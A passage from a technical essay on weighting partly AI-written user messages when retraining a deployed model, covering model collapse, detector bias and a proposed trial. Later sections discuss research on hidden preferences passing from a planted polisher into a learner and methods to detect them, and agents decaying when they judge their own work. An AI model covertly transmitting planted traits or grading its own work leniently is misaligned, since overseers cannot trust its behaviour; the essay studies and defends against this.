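He et al. and Dohmatob et al. therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He et al. generate synthetic data from a model that becomes more accurate as the sample grows, while Dohmatob et al. keep the mismatch between synthetic and real data fixed. A fixed mismatch seems more realistic for polished messages, because a tool that makes opinions sound more neutral will do so however many people use it. Text that repeats the learner's own random errors is closer to He et al.'s setting.

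The language experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* only partly support the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories, and moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expect the improvement to plateau later. But another language model, Mixtral, had written the "original" stories, so the experiment compared two kinds of machine text. In separate simulations of linear regression, they mixed real and synthetic data for five rounds, and the result was always worse than training on the real half alone.

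It remains unclear how much synthetic text is safe to train on. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a model is guaranteed to drift little from the first model if it is trained on exponentially less synthetic data than real data. This guarantee comes from an upper bound on drift, so it doesn't show that more synthetic data would do harm. In their experiment, a small language model trained on Shakespeare stayed stable when they mixed in real text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more human data is needed than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares are not enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still lists keeping enough real data as a way to reduce collapse.

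### Examples that are themselves partly generated

All of these theorems treat each example as either wholly real or wholly synthetic. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did the closest work on partly generated examples in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*. They confirmed that models got worse as the share of wholly synthetic text in their training data rose. They then had a model resample only the tokens in human text to which it already gave a high probability. In a linear model of this process, the test error stays below a fixed limit, whereas it grows with every round of training on wholly generated data. Training on the edited text also improved language models in their experiments.

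This result is encouraging for lightly polished messages, since most of the human text survives. But the procedure changes predictable words, while a polisher often changes the unusual ones. If a user writes that buying would make her feel "nailed to the floor", a polisher may well replace the most informative phrase in the paragraph. The result supports keeping some partly generated text but does not establish what training weight to give text with ordinary polishing.

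One way to extend the simple calculation is to assume that the shift is proportional to the edit magnitude $S$. If fully generated text has a shift of $D$, each mixed message gets a weight of

$$r(S) = \frac{1}{1 + n_m S^2 D^2 / v}$$

If 900 mixed messages have the same edit magnitude, with $D = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, the weight is 1 for untouched text, 0.5 at a magnitude of one-third, 0.2 at two-thirds and 0.1 for fully generated text. Proportionality is a convenient assumption that has not been established. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that even grammar-only edits can change meaning, so the weight for light edits may need to be lower.

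### A weighting procedure

According to *SynthSentry* (2026), existing ways to reduce model collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels for it. The developer of a deployed learner controls the loop but usually has only partial records of where users' text came from. A practical procedure has to work with those records and uncertain detector scores.

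**The weight's role depends on the purpose of training.** If the developer is training the model to write like users, the weight applies to the tokens of the message, as in the loss above. If the developer is training the model on feedback, the weight scales the update that the message causes for an earlier reply. A critique pasted from another assistant might then get a weight of 0.1, and the user's own complaint a weight of 1.

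**Masking machine-written spans.** Where a paste mark, a match with the provider's own outputs or a confident detector shows that a model wrote a passage, the developer can set the passage's target weight to 0, so that the model still reads it as context but trains only on the user's text. Drayson and colleagues did the reverse in their experiments. They masked the 256 tokens of human text that began each sample and trained the model on the 256 generated tokens that followed.

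When a passage's origin is uncertain, the developer should average the training weights for each possible origin, using the probability of each. A threshold can remove a view that some people hold. Suppose a stream has 100 human passages and 100 machine-written ones, and the phrase "building equity" appears in 2 of the human passages and 18 of the machine-written ones. The probability that a passage is human is 10% if it contains the phrase and about 54% if it doesn't, so a threshold of 50% would remove every passage with the phrase, including the 2 that people wrote.

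- With equal weights, 10% of the training text contains the phrase.
- If the developer keeps only passages that are more likely human than not, none of it does.
- If each passage's weight is its probability of being human, 2% of the weighted text contains the phrase, the same as among the human passages.

This is the idea behind *importance sampling*, which Drayson and colleagues used with a machine-text detector. They drew passages for training at different rates according to the detector's confidence, instead of giving them different weights. They also adjusted the detector so that its confidence would better match how often it was right. The method prevented model collapse in their experiments on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved performance when enough human text was present.

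Averaging removes only the differences that the detector responds to. A detector that measured punctuation but not the phrase "building equity" might give every passage a probability of 50%, which would leave the phrase in 10% of the weighted text. Developers should lower the averaged weight when they suspect a shift in content that the detector doesn't measure.

The human text used to check a detector also needs to be varied. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that selecting synthetic data by comparing it with a narrow reference sample removes diversity and can itself cause model collapse. If the reference text is mainly essays by fluent English speakers, unusual but genuine messages from other people could get weights that are too low.

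A provenance tag is a short marker before each passage that gives its origin, such as "typed", "polished" or "pasted from a model". The model being trained can then associate the polisher's phrasing with the "polished" tag and use the "typed" tag when it has to write like a person. Unlike a single weight, tags let the model learn facts from all three kinds of text and style mainly from typed text.

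Tags don't completely remove the shift, however. If polishing changes opinions about housing, jobs and health in different ways, the model has to learn each change separately, which requires typed text on each topic. Tags help most when polishing shifts the text in the same way on every topic. Incorrect tags can do harm, because they teach the model that machine phrasing is typical of typed text. A user could also type something that looks like a tag, so the developer should use special markers that users can't enter.

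**Cap repeated sources.** Survey statisticians have a formula for how much repeated text, such as the housing paragraph that 300 users pasted, should count. If $c$ examples from one source have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about

$$\frac{c}{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 examples are worth 9.7, and no number of further examples can bring the total to more than 10. The developer could therefore cap the source's total weight at 10 and give each of the 300 copies a weight of one-thirtieth. The source may be a model's answer, a shared template or one very active user. The cap should apply only to the repeated text, because the 300 people may have typed 300 different comments about it.

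**Compute the effective sample size.** Unequal weights make a dataset less informative than its number of examples suggests. If example $i$ has weight $\omega_i$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

In the simple case with a shift of 0.05, the 100 typed messages have a weight of 1 and the 900 mixed ones have a weight of 0.31, which gives an effective sample size of 767. With a shift of 0.3, the mixed messages have a weight of 0.012, and the effective sample size falls to 123. If the effective sample size is very low for a group of users, the model has little text for learning about them, and a few unusual messages can have too much influence.

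The effective sample size measures random error but not a shared shift. Weighting all 1,000 messages equally gives the highest possible value, 1,000, even in the case where equal weighting was over seven times worse than exclusion. The formula also treats examples as independent, so the developer has to group copies and messages from the same user before using it.

### Weights for the message about the flat

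Suppose the developer wants the learner to model how people write about buying a home, and knows where each passage of the 365-word message begins and ends. For the polished paragraph, a detector gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for edit magnitudes of 0, one-third, two-thirds and 1. With the weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 from the calculation above, the average is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

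| Passage | Target weight per word | Weighted words | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pasted words | 0 | 0 | Pasted from a model |
| 120 polished words | 0.45 | 54 | Polished |
| 45 typed words | 1 | 45 | Typed |

The user's typed words now account for 45 of the 99 weighted words, or 45% of the message's effect on the loss, compared with 12% under equal weights. The pasted argument remains only as context.

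The weight of 0.45 depends on the assumed shift, the number of similar messages and the detector's probabilities. A developer who uses only a few levels, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, could choose 0.25 because setting the weight too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low.

If the developer wants to train only on the learner's replies, all 365 words can have a target weight of 0, but the developer still has to limit repetition. If 300 users paste the same argument and the learner trains on a reply to each, it may treat that argument as the normal starting point for a conversation about housing. The cap on repeated sources should therefore also apply to replies that depend mainly on the same pasted text.

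If the user pasted the whole message at once and a detector can't separate her 45 words from the other assistant's argument, the safest choice is to mask the entire message and use it only as context, even though the model then won't be trained on her own phrasing.

### When exclusion is the better choice

Excluding mixed text from the training targets makes sense when the developer has plenty of typed text on the same topic from similar users. With 10,000 typed messages, 90,000 mixed ones and a shift of 0.05, the best total weight for the mixed text was 0.04, which would reduce the error by only 4% compared with exclusion. A total weight above 0.08 would produce a larger error than exclusion. Few developers could estimate the shift accurately enough to justify that risk for so small a gain.

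Exclusion is also better when the developer can't reasonably estimate an upper limit on the shift. This can happen when an unknown application has polished the messages, or when a new model produces text that existing detectors don't recognise. The developer can then keep the messages as context and wait for better records before using them as targets.

The learner's own answers are especially poor training targets when users paste them back unchanged. Training on them strengthens the echo described above and may pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning. The user's corrections and comments should stay in the training data.

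Masking keeps the model from learning to imitate machine text, but some messages are better left out of training altogether. For example, thousands of automated requests for search engine spam provide very little information about what people want, and including them would devote much of the model's training to a single operator's project.

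## Testing a weighting rule

The weight of 0.45 for the polished paragraph about the flat came from an assumed shift and a detector's probabilities, and either could be wrong. To find out whether such weights help, a developer has to train models under different weighting rules and compare them. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for partly generated user messages, so the following trial is a proposal.

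### A controlled trial

The developer first needs messages whose provenance is certain. It could recruit 2,000 people, ask each whether they lean towards buying or renting a home, and have them type a message about their situation in an interface that logs every keystroke. A known model then polishes a randomly chosen half of the drafts, and the developer keeps both versions. Random selection separates the model's effect from the differences between people who polish their messages in ordinary use and people who don't.

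The developer then trains copies of one model, each under a different rule:

- Exclusion: only the typed messages are training targets.
- Equal weighting: typed and polished messages count the same.
- Graded weighting: the rule under test.
- Shuffled weights: the same weights as in the graded rule, assigned to messages at random. If these copies do as well as the graded ones, the rule isn't picking out the right messages.
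- Original drafts: the drafts replace their polished versions. This shows roughly how well a perfect rule could do.

One more copy gets no training and serves as a baseline. In each later round, new people write drafts, and each copy polishes them for its own next round. If a copy has acquired a tilt, that tilt then reappears in its training data, as it would in public use.

The test needs to measure task quality, variety and values. For task quality, people can compare pairs of replies without knowing which copy wrote each one. For variety, each copy can write 1,000 messages as a person deciding about a home. If 2% of the participants mention caring for a parent and none of the 1,000 messages do, that copy has lost a minority concern. For values, the participants' stated leanings give the true figure. If 40% of them lean towards buying but 47% of the people a copy simulates do, the error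 is 7 percentage points.

Copies trained under the same rule will also differ by chance. Suppose the error in values has a standard deviation of 3 points across such copies. With five copies per rule, the difference between two rules has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 1.9 points, so a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. Detecting a 2-point difference reliably would take about 35 copies per rule. Few developers could afford that with a full-sized model, so most of the trial would have to use small ones.

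### How long a trial has to run

Kongsilp's study of a shopping agent gives the best evidence on how long to keep testing. It covers 127 runs of up to a year, using versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The agent attempted 30 tasks each day, and each night it trained a small adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights. Regular exams on tasks outside the training set measured its progress.

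The runs differed mainly in how the agent's work was judged. When it was judged by the true outcome, the agent's score in the simulated shop rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Giving it the user's reaction as well didn't help. Five such runs lasted a year, and their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, so a one-week trial would have missed the decline.

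The main difference between agents that improved and agents that decayed was whether failed attempts got into their training data. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts correlated at −0.81 with the final score. This is partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the agents started at about the same level. In 20 runs, a separate model judged the attempts by reading users' reactions. Seven of those agents trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted an attempt to learn from.

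Keeping failures out did not stop scores from falling over a longer period. The strictest of the reaction-reading judges accepted about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was used, and only 2–10% of the accepted attempts in its four surviving runs were failures. Those runs still fell from scores of 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60. Kongsilp leaves the cause open, even though the shortage of examples is the obvious explanation, because runs in an earlier experiment had learned from even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks.

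Correct examples can also come mostly from one subject. In the customer-service test, nearly three-quarters of the larger model's correct examples came from airline tasks. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it was not trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. A weighting rule could have a similar effect if users write their cooking questions themselves but polish their legal questions with AI.

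These results come from very small models and simulated users, and most of what the shopping agent learned was to complete a purchase at all, so they don't show how fast a large assistant would decay. They are still a reason to run the trial well past the point where scores stop rising, and to report each run separately. At two weeks, the five runs with the strictest judge averaged 45, which wasn't representative of any of them because one had collapsed to 0.

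### Planting a harmless preference

The trial described so far measures shifts that the developer thought to ask about. A seeded-trait test checks whether a weighting rule also limits traits that pass to the learner through wording alone. The developer plants a harmless preference in the polisher, has it polish text unrelated to that preference, and then measures the preference in the learner.

Gisler and colleagues showed with dolphin-loving paraphrasers that this can work with prose. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a fuller template in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They make the same comparison between students of animal-loving and neutral teachers on several kinds of task, with five random seeds for each.

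To test a weighting rule, the developer would have the planted and neutral polishers rewrite the same drafts, then train learners on each set under exclusion, equal weighting and graded weighting. If learners trained on the planted polisher's text name dolphins 20 percentage points more often than their neutral controls under equal weighting, but only 6 points more often under graded weighting, the rule has removed 70% of the transfer. If the gap under equal weighting is zero, the test can't measure the rule's effect, because there was no transfer to prevent.

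A test that uses only one animal is quite likely to give a null result. When Egan and colleagues used summaries of news stories, a preference for whales passed to students almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. The question format also matters, since students trained on written-out reasoning showed little preference until the researchers asked them to reason before naming an animal. The developer should therefore test several preferences, using the question format and system prompt that the learner will have in public use.

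The same test could show whether a loss mask is enough. One group of learners would train on ordinary replies, with the planted polisher's text included only as context. If those learners still acquired the preference, masking the loss on that text wouldn't make it safe.

### Finding a trait nobody planted

In practice, the developer won't know which trait to ask about. Egan and colleagues propose a method called STIFLE that looks for unknown traits in the changes to a model's weights. It can tell traits from skills because a teacher's hidden preference should change the student in much the same way whatever the task, while the skills in the training data vary from task to task.

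The method fine-tunes the same base model separately on $m$ datasets from one teacher. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and $S$ a matrix that records how much the changes vary around that average. The estimated trait is the direction

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

Applying $S^{-1}$ shrinks the average change along directions where the datasets disagree. Suppose the changes along a skill have an average of 5 and a variance of 4, the changes along the trait have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently. The average change points mainly towards the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

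The developer can then exaggerate the model's movement along $\hat{u}$ and read its output. In the experiments, models altered this way mentioned the planted animal even when asked questions such as what the capital of France is. Once the developer knows the trait, they can remove it with a smaller adjustment.

Egan and colleagues tested this on nine animals and ten tasks, estimating the direction from nine tasks and applying it to the tenth. They report that they could remove the preference in every task without harming performance, though they had no performance measure for the coding task. They didn't test how often someone who didn't know the animal could identify it from the exaggerated output, which is what a developer facing an unknown trait would most want to know.

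The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model, rank-8 adapters and the same planting prompt for every task. They didn't test traits that appear only in some circumstances, such as a sales pitch triggered by a question about mortgages. The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. A polisher's ordinary style would probably also be consistent across tasks, so the method might detect a habit such as writing tidy paragraphs before it detects a worrying trait.

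To use STIFLE on user messages, a developer would have to gather text from one polishing tool, divide it by topic and train a separate adapter on each part. The developer could do this for its own products, but not for messages polished by dozens of unknown tools.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the finished student and placebo students trained without a planted trait. The placebos show how much ordinary training changes a model. The audit recovered traits tied to particular words, such as a favourite animal, but missed a behaviour in the body of the model. A clean result from this audit is therefore weak evidence that the student's behaviour hasn't changed.

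### Who loses influence

A rule can pass all of these tests and still give some people less weight than others. Detectors might mistakenly flag these people's unassisted writing, or these people might use AI to polish their writing more often than others do.

The first problem became well known in 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays by Chinese students taking the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison with a current commercial detector, Plagramme, and added Czech essays. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. The table gives the share of texts that detectors flagged as AI-generated:

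| Detector | Group studied | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, 2023 (average) | Chinese TOEFL candidates: 61.3% | US pupils: 5.1% |
| Plagramme | Chinese TOEFL candidates: 23.1% | US pupils: 0% |
| Plagramme | Non-native writers of Czech: 2.0% | Czech pupils: 1.0% |
| OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector | Likely autistic writers: 1.9% | General Reddit users: 1.5% |

The bias has shrunk a lot in English but hasn't disappeared, and Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in Czech. They suggest that learners of English have a limited vocabulary, which makes their writing predictable, like machine text, while learners of Czech make enough grammatical errors to make their writing look unpredictable. The English comparison rests on fewer than 100 essays per group. The difference for autistic writers is small, and it comes from a detector that developers would be unlikely to use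 now.

The choice of detector can matter more than its age. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, using 135,389 before-and-after pairs of professionally edited text. On unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of word predictability. Human editing lowered this share from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector and raised it from 19.9% to 27.3% for another. These detectors were partly measuring style, although editing changed the scores enough to matter for only seven of the 13.

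Detectors do much worse in some languages. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five public detectors on 1,530 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT, and one flagged 81.4% as machine-written. With each detector's threshold set to flag about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of machine text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also largely fail on non-Latin scripts and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish.

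The best current detectors make few mistakes on unassisted English writing, so the second problem is now the larger one for their users. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of a set of abstracts from 2013–15. After a model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. Polishing often had the opposite effect in 2023, when it could help a second-language writer avoid a false flag. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT was asked to improve their word choice.

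A graded rule also depends on intermediate labels between "human" and "AI", where detectors are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds very low rates of false "AI" labels on essays written before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's false-label rate rises about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts are also counted.

The people who use AI most to polish their writing are presumably those who find writing hardest, including second-language writers and people with dyslexia. There is little evidence about users of assistive tools. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, covers seven dimensions, including age, dialect and political leaning, but not the use of assistive tools.

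### Restoring a group's share

Suppose a stream has 1,000 messages of equal length, 200 of them from second-language writers. Suppose also that a model polished 80% of those 200 messages and 20% of the other 800, and that the detector makes no mistakes.

If each polished message has a weight of 0.45, the second-language writers' 40 typed and 160 polished messages have a total weight of $40 + 160 \times 0.45 = 112$. The other 800 messages have a total weight of $640 + 160 \times 0.45 = 712$. The second-language writers sent 20% of the messages but provide 13.6% of the training signal.

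The developer can restore their share in several ways:

| Rule | Second-language writers' share | Polished text's share of the signal | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 32% | 1,000 |
| Polished text at 0.45 | 13.6% | 17.5% | 912 |
| The same, with all the group's weights multiplied by 1.59 | 20% | 20.9% | 926 |
| The same, with only the group's typed messages raised, to 2.65 each | 20% | 16.2% | 804 |
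| Polished text excluded | 5.9% | 0% | 680 |
| The same, with the group's typed messages raised to 4 each | 20% | 0% | 500 |

Multiplying all the group's weights keeps the effective sample size high but restores some of the influence of the polisher's phrasing. Raising only the weights of the typed messages avoids this, but then 40 messages have to represent 200. Their writers may be the most fluent or confident members of the group, so the group could have the right total influence on the learner while its other members have too little. For a rule with a weight of 0.45, multiplying all the weights is usually better, unless the seeded-trait test shows that the polisher passes on something harmful.

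Survey researchers call this kind of correction *poststratification*. Visokay and colleagues use it to estimate AI text on the web, weighting each group of pages by its share of all eligible pages. To apply it to users, the developer has to know which group each user belongs to. It can see the language of a message, but not whether English is the writer's second language or whether a disability makes typing difficult. Guessing this from the writing would be intrusive and often wrong. Instead, a voluntary survey of a small sample could show how often different groups polish their messages, and the developer could correct by language and region where these match the groups well enough.

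Restoring shares doesn't repair a detector that mistakes a group's own writing for machine text, because the group's messages that happened to look human would still get the most weight. The detector needs separate thresholds by language and message length. In Ozaman, a detector trained on Kazakh flagged 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words and 7.6% at full length. With its threshold reset to flag about 1% of human text, it caught only 47.1% of the passages from one Kazakh-built model. Using that threshold, the developer would wrongly discount fewer Kazakh speakers but give full weight to more machine text in Kazakh.

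### Signs of failure during use

A rule that works in a trial can stop working as assistants and users change. A detector's scores drift when new models appear, and the flagged share of the stream is not a reliable measure of this drift. If the share falls from 12% to 8%, people may be pasting less, or the detector may be missing a new assistant's text. Paste marks help to tell the two apart, because if pasting holds steady while the flagged share falls, the detector is probably missing text. The developer should also run the detector every month on a fixed set of old human text and on fresh text from newly released assistants. Ozaman's final detector caught 85.2% of text from the models it had trained on but 61.3% from the two Kazakh-built ones. Its settings were chosen with knowledge of the test results, so it might catch even less text from new models.

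The effective sample size can shrink even while traffic grows. If assistants start to write more like people, the detector will become less certain about everyone's messages, and a rule that lowers weights under uncertainty will discount more human writing each month. The developer should track the effective sample size separately for each language and topic, because the total can stay high while one group's falls close to zero. When a group's effective sample size is too low, pausing updates for that group is safer than increasing the weight of its few remaining messages.

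The hardest failure to notice is a change in a model's values that leaves its task scores steady. In the experiments by Egan and colleagues, removing a planted preference barely changed how well the models did their tasks, so a developer watching only those scores wouldn't have known whether the preference was there. The developer therefore needs to ask every new version the same set of questions without a correct answer, such as whether a person with uncertain plans should buy a flat.

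Users' views also change for ordinary reasons, such as a rise in mortgage rates. A small second copy of the learner, trained only on typed messages, can help separate the causes. If both copies move towards renting, users have probably changed their minds. If only the main learner moves, the mixed text is the more likely cause. The comparison can't detect a framing that users absorbed from an assistant and now type themselves, because that would move both copies.
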